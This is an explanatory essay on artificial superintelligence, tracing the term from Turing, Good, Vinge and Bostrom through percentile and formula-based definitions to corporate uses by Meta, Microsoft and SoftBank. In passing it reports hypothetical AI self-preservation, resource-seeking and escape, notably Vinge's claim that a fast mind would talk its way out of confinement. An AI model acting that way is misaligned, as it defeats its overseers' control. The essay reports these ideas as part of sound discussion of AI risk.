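# Artificial Superintelligence: Present Reality or Future Hypothesis?

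## Where the word came from and the three questions it raises

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields of thought. The idea is older than the name. Mathematicians wrote about machines cleverer than any person from the 1950s onwards, and philosophers took up the subject in the 1990s. Since 2023 companies, journalists and politicians have also used the word, often more loosely. People now disagree about whether ASI is already here, some years away or impossible, partly because they are answering different questions.

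### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

In 1951, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, he thought, the species should feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another passage from the same year, he expected such machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

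A definition followed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which calls a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The University of Cambridge describes the mathematician I. J. Good as a Bletchley Park codebreaker and a friend of Turing.

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore design a better machine, which can design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The machine's superior design ability follows from the definition, but the explosion also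 depends on the assumption that each improvement does not make the next one much harder to find. Critics later challenged that assumption.

Good used the idea to argue for building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. Most of the rest of the paper is about the brain, because Good thought engineers would need to understand human thought better before they could design such a machine. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

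Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used it differently, to mark the point where forecasting stops. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. The term compares this point to the centre of a black hole. Vinge argued that once minds greater than human ones are driving events, people can no longer work out what comes next.

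Vinge (1993) set out the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted Good's definition and Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge himself said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady growth of computer hardware.

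Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise, not all of them artificial: computers, large networks that might "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity," a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity," which is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years might still yield no human insight.

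He was pessimistic about control. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He thought people could still influence the conditions in which it began.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its name and the definition that most later writers start from. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. A company or the scientific community does not count, because it is not a single intellect and does many things worse than one person can, such as holding a conversation in real time.

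In that essay, Bostrom tried to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, starting with the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal carries about 5 bits. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by comparing part of the human retina with a computer program that does the same work.

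The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom relied on neuroscientists discovering the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, an estimate he called "a wild guess".

Computers reached the lower hardware estimate on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, above Moravec's figure, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. A computer had matched one respectable estimate of a brain's processing power but was nothing like a mind, so raw speed was not enough to count as evidence of ASI.

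Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, was mainly about danger and control. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said he had wanted to draw attention to the risk and help people see which research projects they could pursue. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) considered superintelligence very likely if scientific progress continued, but not certain, and its timing hard to predict.

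*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviews the book and sets out its central argument. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could logically want only to count blades of grass. Yet agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An ASI with a carelessly chosen goal could therefore cause a catastrophe even if it had no hostility to people.

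Brundage also reports three doubts about the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no single thing to improve and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the whole world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that problems may grow so complex that machines reach a limit, as humans may too. Hanson's and Grace's points count against a sudden leap but still allow for gradual progress. Bengio's goes further, since such a limit might leave computers as intelligent as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but never far more intelligent.

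### Narrow AI, AGI and ASI

Most accounts place ASI at the end of a sequence that begins with narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives chess, image recognition and medical diagnosis as examples. Some of these narrow systems are already superhuman in their own field. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster but cannot do anything outside chess.

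Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. The term is newer than Good's. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how future technologies might set off an arms race, but it spread through a later, separate suggestion by the AI researcher Shane Legg. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for book title ideas in about 2002, and Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same thing, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel had reservations about the new phrase too, because no real intelligence is completely general. That reservation still matters. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, updated in July 2026, describes AGI as hypothetical and notes that there is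 no consensus on what would qualify.

ASI is broader than the chess program and more capable than AGI. The popular website Wait But Why described it as AI "way smarter than any human, across the board". A machine that matched an ordinary office worker at every task would be an AGI but would fall well short of ASI. A machine that made brilliant discoveries in chemistry but could do nothing else would also fall well short of ASI.

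People first discussed ASI as a future event because they expected it to come after AGI, which did not yet exist. In 1993 Vinge observed that most of the controversy was still about whether a machine could equal a human at all; if it could, he had little doubt that something cleverer would follow shortly. Bostrom expected the interval to be short because AIs would help build better AIs, faster chips would speed up any AI that already existed, and one system could copy another's skills without repeating the training. Tim Rocktäschel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a short interval. He told Live Science that, in his personal opinion, ASI would follow AGI "maybe a few years after".

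However, Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't mention a date, so each would apply to a machine as soon as it met them. They described future machines because computers in 1965 and 1998 couldn't meet them, and computers have changed a great deal since. ASI also doesn't have to arrive in the expected order. A system may be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, which makes it hard to say when it matched them.

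### Three separate questions

Anyone who asks whether ASI is real may be asking one of the following:

- Does the term have a clear meaning, so that people could agree on what would count?
- Does anything that exists now fit it? In other words, does the term have an instance?
- Does the expectation of it affect what people decide today?

The answers to the three questions can differ. Suppose a council publishes plans for a bridge to an island that people can reach only by ferry. The answer to the first question is yes, because everyone knows what the council means by the bridge from drawings that show where it will stand and how many lanes it will have. The answer to the second is no, because the bridge does not exist. The answer to the third is yes, because house prices on the island have gone up, a builder has borrowed money to put up flats, and the ferry company has decided not to buy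 a new boat.

The builder's debt is real even if the council cancels the project. The higher prices are not evidence that a bridge exists, but they may affect whether one gets built. Richer islanders might help pay for it, or the council might no longer be able to afford the land for the approach road. A performative expectation is a belief about the future that changes what people do now, and so helps or hinders its own fulfilment.

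ASI is a harder case than the bridge because people do not agree on what the term means. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Two people can then examine the same AI system and disagree about whether it is ASI only because they define the term differently. People need to agree on a definition before they can look for an example, but investors and governments can act on their expectations of ASI even if they understand the idea differently.

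They were doing so long before anyone had a candidate to point to. In a 1983 passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote that the singularity "already haunts" some science-fiction writers. He thought it had made realistic stories about the far future impossible unless the author added an intervening nuclear war to slow progress. Brundage reports that Elon Musk later gave $10 million for research on keeping highly intelligent AI safe, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom, at a time when such systems might still have been decades away. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) called superintelligent AI a "speculative prospect" and derived aims for long-term policy from it.

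"ASI is real" and "ASI is speculative" can therefore both be true. An investor who calls it real may mean that the prospect of ASI already determines where money goes, while an engineer who calls it speculative may mean that no existing system meets the definition. In a single article, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane regard the intelligence explosion as theoretical and unconfirmed by evidence, but also think the prospect of it drives a global race towards AGI.

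The two statements conflict only when they answer the same question under the same definition. If the investor means that some current model far exceeds people in nearly all fields, and the engineer denies it, then one of them is wrong, and only evidence about what the model can do, not the size of the investment, will show which. The engineer could also be right about the model but wrong to conclude that ASI has no consequences yet.

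## What the main definitions require

Research definitions of ASI differ in the range of tasks they cover, the comparison group they use, and how far the machine must outperform that group. The comparison group may be one median adult, the best expert in each field, or an organisation of thousands. The same machine can therefore meet one definition and fail another. Companies and legislators also define the term for their own purposes.

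### From the cleverest person to every person at once

Good's ultraintelligent machine must be far better than any person at every intellectual activity. It must therefore beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. No human meets that standard, because the best mathematician is not also the best novelist. Good did not specify how much better the machine must be, beyond the word "far".

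Bostrom's 1998 definition relaxed the required range to "practically every field", so a machine could have an occasional weak spot. Otherwise, it must be "much smarter" than the best human brains. The fields include social skills, so a machine that only did well in examinations would fail. The intellect can be made of anything (his examples include networked computers and cultured brain tissue) and need not be conscious.

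Bostrom's 2014 book says a superintelligence must greatly exceed "the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest" (Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*), whereas his 1998 definition used the best human brains as the comparison. Taken literally, the 2014 wording would include a machine that greatly exceeded ordinary people but only equalled the top specialists, which the 1998 wording would exclude. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, but later writers usually quote the 2014 version.

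The book also describes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Together they vastly outperform any current thinking system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far more intelligent in kind, much as people differ from other animals.

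The three forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Ten people do much better when the work divides easily, as in checking a warehouse of receipts. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so the differences might not last.

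For the collective form, Bostrom also changed the comparison group, setting the threshold by what groups of people could do in the early twenty-first century. He remarked that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. A group can therefore count as superintelligent compared with one period but not another.

### Percentiles and measured margins

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced words such as "much" with percentiles. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists their six levels of performance in a summary of the paper:

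- Level 0: no AI
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than 100% of humans

The paper grades generality separately, so each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table. At Level 5, the narrow box contains AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. The general box contains ASI, with the note "not yet achieved".

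Level 5 covers a wide set of cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Only ability counts, not how the system produces its results or whether anyone has put it to use. The system must outperform everyone, but by any margin, so one that only slightly beat the world's best person at each task would qualify. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both require a larger margin.

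*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) restates Level 2 as median skilled performance "across most tasks". If "most" also applies at Level 5, a system could perform worse than people on a sizeable minority of tasks and still count as ASI.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts a number on the margin. It sorts tasks into families and compares the machine with a group of experts working under the same conditions. For each family, it calculates:

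m = (A − H) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here A is the machine's average score, H is the experts' average score, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the gap between their scores across tasks. The machine counts as superhuman in that family if m reaches a chosen threshold, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, it must surpass the experts in every family tested.

However, this margin measures confidence that a lead exists, not the size of the lead. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. A lead of 2 points is then enough to pass with 100 tasks in the family, and 0.2 points is enough with 10,000. An evaluator could therefore make the test long enough to certify a machine as superhuman even though it is only slightly better than the experts.

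The same scale also requires the machine to keep improving itself at an increasing rate. Good described self-improvement as something a superior machine would be able to do. Here it is part of the definition, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything but then stayed the same would not qualify as superintelligent.

### Ten years of work by a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a much stricter standard for ASI. It describes AGI as a system at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, but requires ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

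Under one definition, an ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts who coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also do so in less time, perhaps a tenth or less. With 20,000 experts, that means surpassing 200,000 years of expert work in one year. The ASI must be able to do this for virtually any problem people might choose, not only scientific ones.

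An ASI has to beat the best result people could achieve, however they organized themselves. If one brilliant person working alone would do better than a committee, the ASI has to beat that person.

This leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that matches experts across a broad set of fields, without surpassing them, would arguably also be a form of artificial superintelligence. Such a system would be more capable than any single person but would fall far short of their own standard. They consider finer distinctions unnecessary for studying how AI might progress beyond AGI.

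The definition includes the 2010 date because people become more capable as their tools improve. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers may take someone several minutes with pencil and paper, but it takes a few seconds with a calculator. A machine that needs one minute is faster than the person with the pencil but slower than the person with the calculator. Textbooks and education also raise human performance, so comparing machines with "humans" without a date sets a standard that changes over time.

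AI makes the problem worse because it is one of the tools. If the experts can use the system they are competing against, they can hand in its answer as their own, so they never have to do worse than the system and no system could qualify. Genewein and colleagues also consider an extreme version, in which people first build an ASI and then use it to solve the task. They judge that their hypothetical experts could not do this in ten years with only 2010 technology.

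If a definition compares machines with people at a fixed date, a machine could pass the test and still be no better than the people of its own time. By 2040, for example, an ordinary company with ordinary software might outperform the experts of 2010 at many tasks.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that avoids fixed dates, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. Suppose experts score 30 on a test by themselves, the system scores 90, and the two together score 94. The system scores three times as high as the experts, but it doesn't meet the definition because they still add four points.

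They rejected this version for two reasons. It is harder to meet, possibly much harder if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. Its name also encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer add any thinking to the system's work, somebody would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful.

### Five test cases

The following table applies these definitions to a calculator, AlphaFold, a large corporation, a million copies of an AI with median human ability, and a single system that is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.

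| Case | Good | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No: arithmetic only | No: arithmetic only | No: arithmetic only | No: arithmetic only |
| AlphaFold | No: one activity | No: superintelligent in one domain | Narrow version only | No: explicitly excluded |
| Large corporation | No: not a machine | No: not a single intellect | No: not an AI system | No: it is part of the comparison group |
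| Million copies of a median-human AI | No, unless the group surpasses the best person at everything | Only as a collective, and only if it vastly outperforms today's organisations | Unclear: depends on whether the copies count as one system | Possible, but only if they outperform the experts |
| System of uneven ability | No: one weakness is enough to fail | Depends on how many fields it fails in | Depends on what "most tasks" means | Depends on what "virtually all" means |

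A calculator is not superintelligent because it can do too few kinds of task, although no person can match it at arithmetic. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, also argue that people have always built devices to extend their ability to calculate, and that nobody regards an abacus or a slide rule as more intelligent than its user. Erler and Müller similarly argue that a calculator does the mathematics for its users rather than making them better at it.

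AlphaFold is harder to dismiss as a mere device because its results are scientific discoveries, but it fails every general definition because it can't do anything outside its field. Bostrom calls such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences. A headline writer using the term this way could truthfully report that superintelligence has existed since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but the story would be about a narrow superhuman system, not ASI.

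#### The corporation

Bostrom doesn't count a corporation as a single intellect, although it can design an aircraft, which no individual can do. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that corporations are superhuman at work they can divide among many employees, but at best about as good as a very able person at other work. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* also concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

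Speed is one of the weaknesses of large organizations. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large chain's shop. The chain can respond only as fast as an employee can, and any extra intelligence it brings comes from procedures it worked out months earlier.

Genewein and colleagues avoid the argument about whether an organisation has a mind. They give large corporations as an example of how large a group an ASI has to outperform. A corporation can't be far better than itself, so it can't qualify as an ASI.

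#### The million copies

A million copies of an AI with the ability of a median human would outnumber the workforce of all but the largest companies. What they could achieve depends on the task. They could quickly check every bridge in a country for cracks, but they might not find a proof that needs one exceptionally good idea.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each copy suggests one idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 100 ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 100 copies to a million only about doubles the best idea's distance above the average. A single mind whose ordinary ideas were five standard deviations above that average would match the best of the million every time.

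Two of the model's assumptions favour the copies. The first is that their ideas are independent, although identical copies are likely to repeat one another. The second is that a copy of median ability can recognise the best idea.

On the other hand, copies of an AI can do things that a crowd of people can't. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy an AI's memory together with its code, so if one copy learned surgery, the others could have the same knowledge. Copies can also run faster on better computers and share what they learn almost directly. A million AIs might start at the median and soon move well above it, so whether they qualify may depend on when someone tests them.

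#### The system of uneven ability

Under Good's definition, a single weakness disqualifies a system. The other definitions allow some weaknesses without specifying how many. Genewein and colleagues expect abilities to be uneven, and say the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks because current models already are.

The answer also depends on how people divide up the fields. Suppose a system outperforms everyone at everything except physical craft. If craft is one field out of a hundred, the system fails in 1% of fields. If craft is instead split into 33 trades, such as carpentry, plumbing and tailoring, the same system fails in a quarter of fields. Most people would accept the phrase "virtually all" only in the first case.

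### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

All these definitions assume that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall. Robin Hanson doubts the intelligence explosion because he sees intelligence as a name for many separate skills, and his reasoning applies to these definitions too. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence without settling on one.

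Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the leading AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that even humans have general intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't see which abilities they lack. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is very good only compared with other people. They conclude that he is bad at chess by the standard of modern chess programs, which all play much better than he does and are not especially hard to write.

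Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

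They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method works best for every problem. A system with limited energy that spreads it over endlessly many tasks will have almost none for each. They conclude that definitions covering every computable task are not feasible, and that neither is the definition in Morris and colleagues, because it requires high performance over a wide range of tasks.

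The argument about energy works against a machine that is good at literally everything, but it is much weaker against the definitions of ASI, which cover only what people do or care about. Humanity already performs all those tasks at a human level with limited resources. To rule out ASI, one would have to show that a single system can't combine and exceed those abilities, and the theorem doesn't show that. If people are as specialised as Goldfeder and colleagues say, human performance may be an easy standard to beat.

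Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a proposed replacement definition, means AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also learn to do tasks that people cannot. The measure is how quickly the system learns a new task, which is practical because nobody has to test it on everything in advance. But someone still has to decide which tasks count as important.

The economists Dominitz and Manski think that attempts to define intelligence tend to replace one vague word with another. They suggest that an intelligent decision-maker considers a realistic set of possibilities, neither ruling out things that might be true nor ignoring good evidence. But they admit that "realistic" is no clearer than "intelligent".

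Their main example is missing data. Suppose 40% of the people in a survey don't answer, and half of those who do answer support a new tax. Total support could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the people who didn't answer support the tax, to 70%, if all of them do. Interviewing more people won't narrow this range if the same proportion refuse to answer. Researchers can get a single figure of 50% by assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, but they can't test that assumption with the survey alone.

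Experts disagree about whether it is better for a machine to report a single figure, such as 50%, or a range, such as 30% to 70%. Dominitz and Manski reserve "superintelligent" for a machine that could somehow solve such problems, which is a different standard from outperforming people. Their example also shows a gap in the other definitions, because a phrase such as "virtually all domains" includes many tasks for which people have no agreed way to score the result, so they can't yet tell whether a machine has outperformed them.

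### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to answer the objection with a single scale that doesn't refer to humans. An IQ score shows how someone performs relative to a larger group. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure for machines, because they thought some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the average would change whenever technology improved.

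In words, their definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment, meaning a situation that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. A game of chess is one example.
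- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
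- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the final score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Doing well in the simpler one therefore adds 1,024 times as much to the score as doing equally well in the other.

The formula uses rewards because a tester can't assume that every agent understands instructions. Researchers who test animals have the same problem, so they use food to show the animal what they want.

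The score puts a calculator, a dog and an ASI on one scale. A chess program would score very low because it would do badly in almost every environment except chess. The score also avoids the No Free Lunch theorem, which assumes that all possible problems are equally important. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so some agents are better than others overall. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly.

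No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score only as a guide for placing ASI above AGI on a continuous scale, and don't calculate a value for either.

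Dominitz and Manski object to the weights because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to occur than complex ones. They also find "simplicity" vague. The formula defines it exactly, but the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so a different language changes the weights.

A more practical difficulty is that the score gives almost no weight to the tasks people care about, such as running a hospital, because they are extremely complex. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but people would again have to decide which tasks to include.

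### Beating humans task by task

A more modest approach is to compare the machine with people on each task separately, without a total score, and check whether the machine wins on every task. Decision theorists use the same idea, called dominance, to compare actions. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski note that almost everyone agrees on rejecting a dominated action.

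This partly answers the objection that intelligence is not one scale. If a machine far outperformed every person and organisation at every task, people who thought social skill mattered most would have to call it superior, and so would people who favoured mathematics. It is therefore clear whether the term ASI applies to a machine that outperforms humans at every task or, like the calculator, at almost none, and the disagreements are about machines in between.

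A hypothetical test has three tasks: proving theorems, translating contracts and calming angry customers. Humans score 1 on each, while a system scores 10, 3 and 0.8. The system's average is (10 + 3 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 4.6, more than four times the human average, so it is far ahead by that measure. But neither side is superior by dominance, which requires winning on every task, because the system is better at the first two tasks and people are better at calming customers.

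The average of 4.6 weights the three tasks equally. If calming customers had 80% of the weight and the other two tasks 10% each, the system's average would fall to 1.94. At 97%, with the rest again split equally, it would fall to about 0.97, slightly below the human average. Someone who requires only that the system beat the human average will call it superior under almost any weights. If they require three times the human average, they will call it superior with equal weights but not when calming customers has 80% of the weight.

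Dividing up the tasks differently also changes the weights, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the testers replace "calming angry customers" with ten separate tasks, such as doing it by phone, by letter and in person, and the system scores 0.8 on each. There are now twelve tasks, and the average is (10 + 3 + 8) ÷ 12 = 1.75, although the system's abilities haven't changed.

Other ways of combining the scores give different results. Dominitz and Manski describe two that don't need weights, both designed for choosing between actions. The maximin rule compares only the worst scores. The system's is 0.8 and the humans' is 1, so the humans win. The minimax-regret rule compares each side's largest shortfall from the best available score. Humans fall 9 points behind on theorems, while the system never falls more than 0.2 behind, so the system wins. In decision theory, neither rule counts as more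 intelligent than the other.

Splitting intelligence into a list of abilities still leaves open how to weigh them against each other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Such a list can show where a system is weak, but not whether being far ahead in reasoning makes up for being slightly behind in social skill.

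Which weaknesses matter depends on how the tasks are weighted. A mathematics institute might give no weight to calming customers and regard the system as far superior to any of its staff, while a complaints department might give that task nearly all the weight and decide not to buy it. They could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is better than people. A definition that requires ASI to outperform people at "nearly all" tasks doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone still has to decide whether calming customers is one of the exceptions.

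## How companies, the press and politicians use the word

Researchers disagree about how many weaknesses a system can have and still count as an ASI. Companies have put "superintelligence" into their names and plans, usually without mentioning that question. Bostrom's 1998 definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, is a convenient standard for comparing how companies use the word. A company can weaken this definition by requiring a smaller lead, covering fewer fields, or comparing the machine with ordinary people instead of the best ones.

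### What the companies promise

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving that company. On its website, Safe Superintelligence calls superintelligence "within reach" and promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but it doesn't define the term. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that Sutskever meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in the "trust and safety" work of internet companies. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the planned product is weaker than Bostrom's superintelligence, and outsiders would have no published standard for checking a claim that the company had finished it.

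Meta gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In a memo to staff obtained by Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A month later, in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that it was "now in sight" because Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly.

Zuckerberg didn't define the word either. He said a "personal superintelligence" would, for example, help its owner reach their goals, create things and be a better friend, and he expected people to use it through devices like glasses that see and hear what they do. A capable human assistant already does much of this without being smarter than the best human brains, so the description is far weaker than Bostrom's definition. Yet Zuckerberg also expected AI to make discoveries that nobody can imagine today,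 which would take a much more powerful machine than those tasks would.

#### Microsoft's three versions

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, did define the term. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes "far beyond that performance". This definition is at least as broad as Bostrom's, since "all tasks" allows no exceptions, but Suleyman didn't specify which humans he was comparing AI with.

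Microsoft is instead aiming for what Suleyman calls "humanist superintelligence". He described it as systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited freedom to act alone. He thought a series of focused systems would be easier to control, and said he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a machine that is smarter than they are and keeps improving. Under Bostrom's definition, each system would be superintelligent in at most one domain. On the team's page, Suleyman defined the phrase by control and service to humanity, and did not specify a level of ability.

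"Medical superintelligence" uses the word in an even weaker sense. Suleyman expected "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", together with good planning in hospitals and clinics. Such a program would cover more of medicine than any one doctor can, but it would only equal the specialists in each branch.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) presents Microsoft's evidence from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case became an exercise in which the system reads the patient's first symptoms, asks questions, orders tests at a virtual price and names a disease. Microsoft's program makes language models act as a panel of doctors. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

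The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI. King and Nori acknowledged that the program still needed testing on everyday illnesses. Suleyman later wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% was the average for the 21 doctors, so the best of them almost certainly scored higher. Even if Bostrom's standard were limited to one field, the program would have to be much better than the leading specialist in each disease to meet it.

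In April 2026 Suleyman went further, telling The Verge in an interview reproduced by TechYes (2026) that superintelligence "is really about" whether models can deliver "product value" to the businesses that depend on Microsoft. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *The two wildest stories today in tech* that this would make mobile phones and Microsoft Word superintelligent. Marcus is right if Suleyman was giving a definition, but Suleyman may only have been describing his team's priorities. By June Suleyman was calling Microsoft's latest models building blocks for future superintelligence (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO*), which suggests he didn't think customers already had it.

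#### SoftBank and Alibaba

Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has set both the highest standard for superintelligence and one of the lowest. *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024) reports that in June 2024 he predicted ASI 10,000 times smarter than humans within ten years. He expected AGI in three to five years and thought it would be only about ten times smarter than humans. Taken literally, Son's AGI would probably already be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

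The numbers are hard to take literally, because "10,000 times smarter" needs a scale that starts at zero. IQ only measures people relative to one another, so it isn't such a scale. The Legg-Hutter score starts at zero, but no agent can score above 1 because the score's weights add up to no more than 1. A machine could score 10,000 times as high as a person only if the person scored 0.0001 or less, and nobody can calculate whether that is true.

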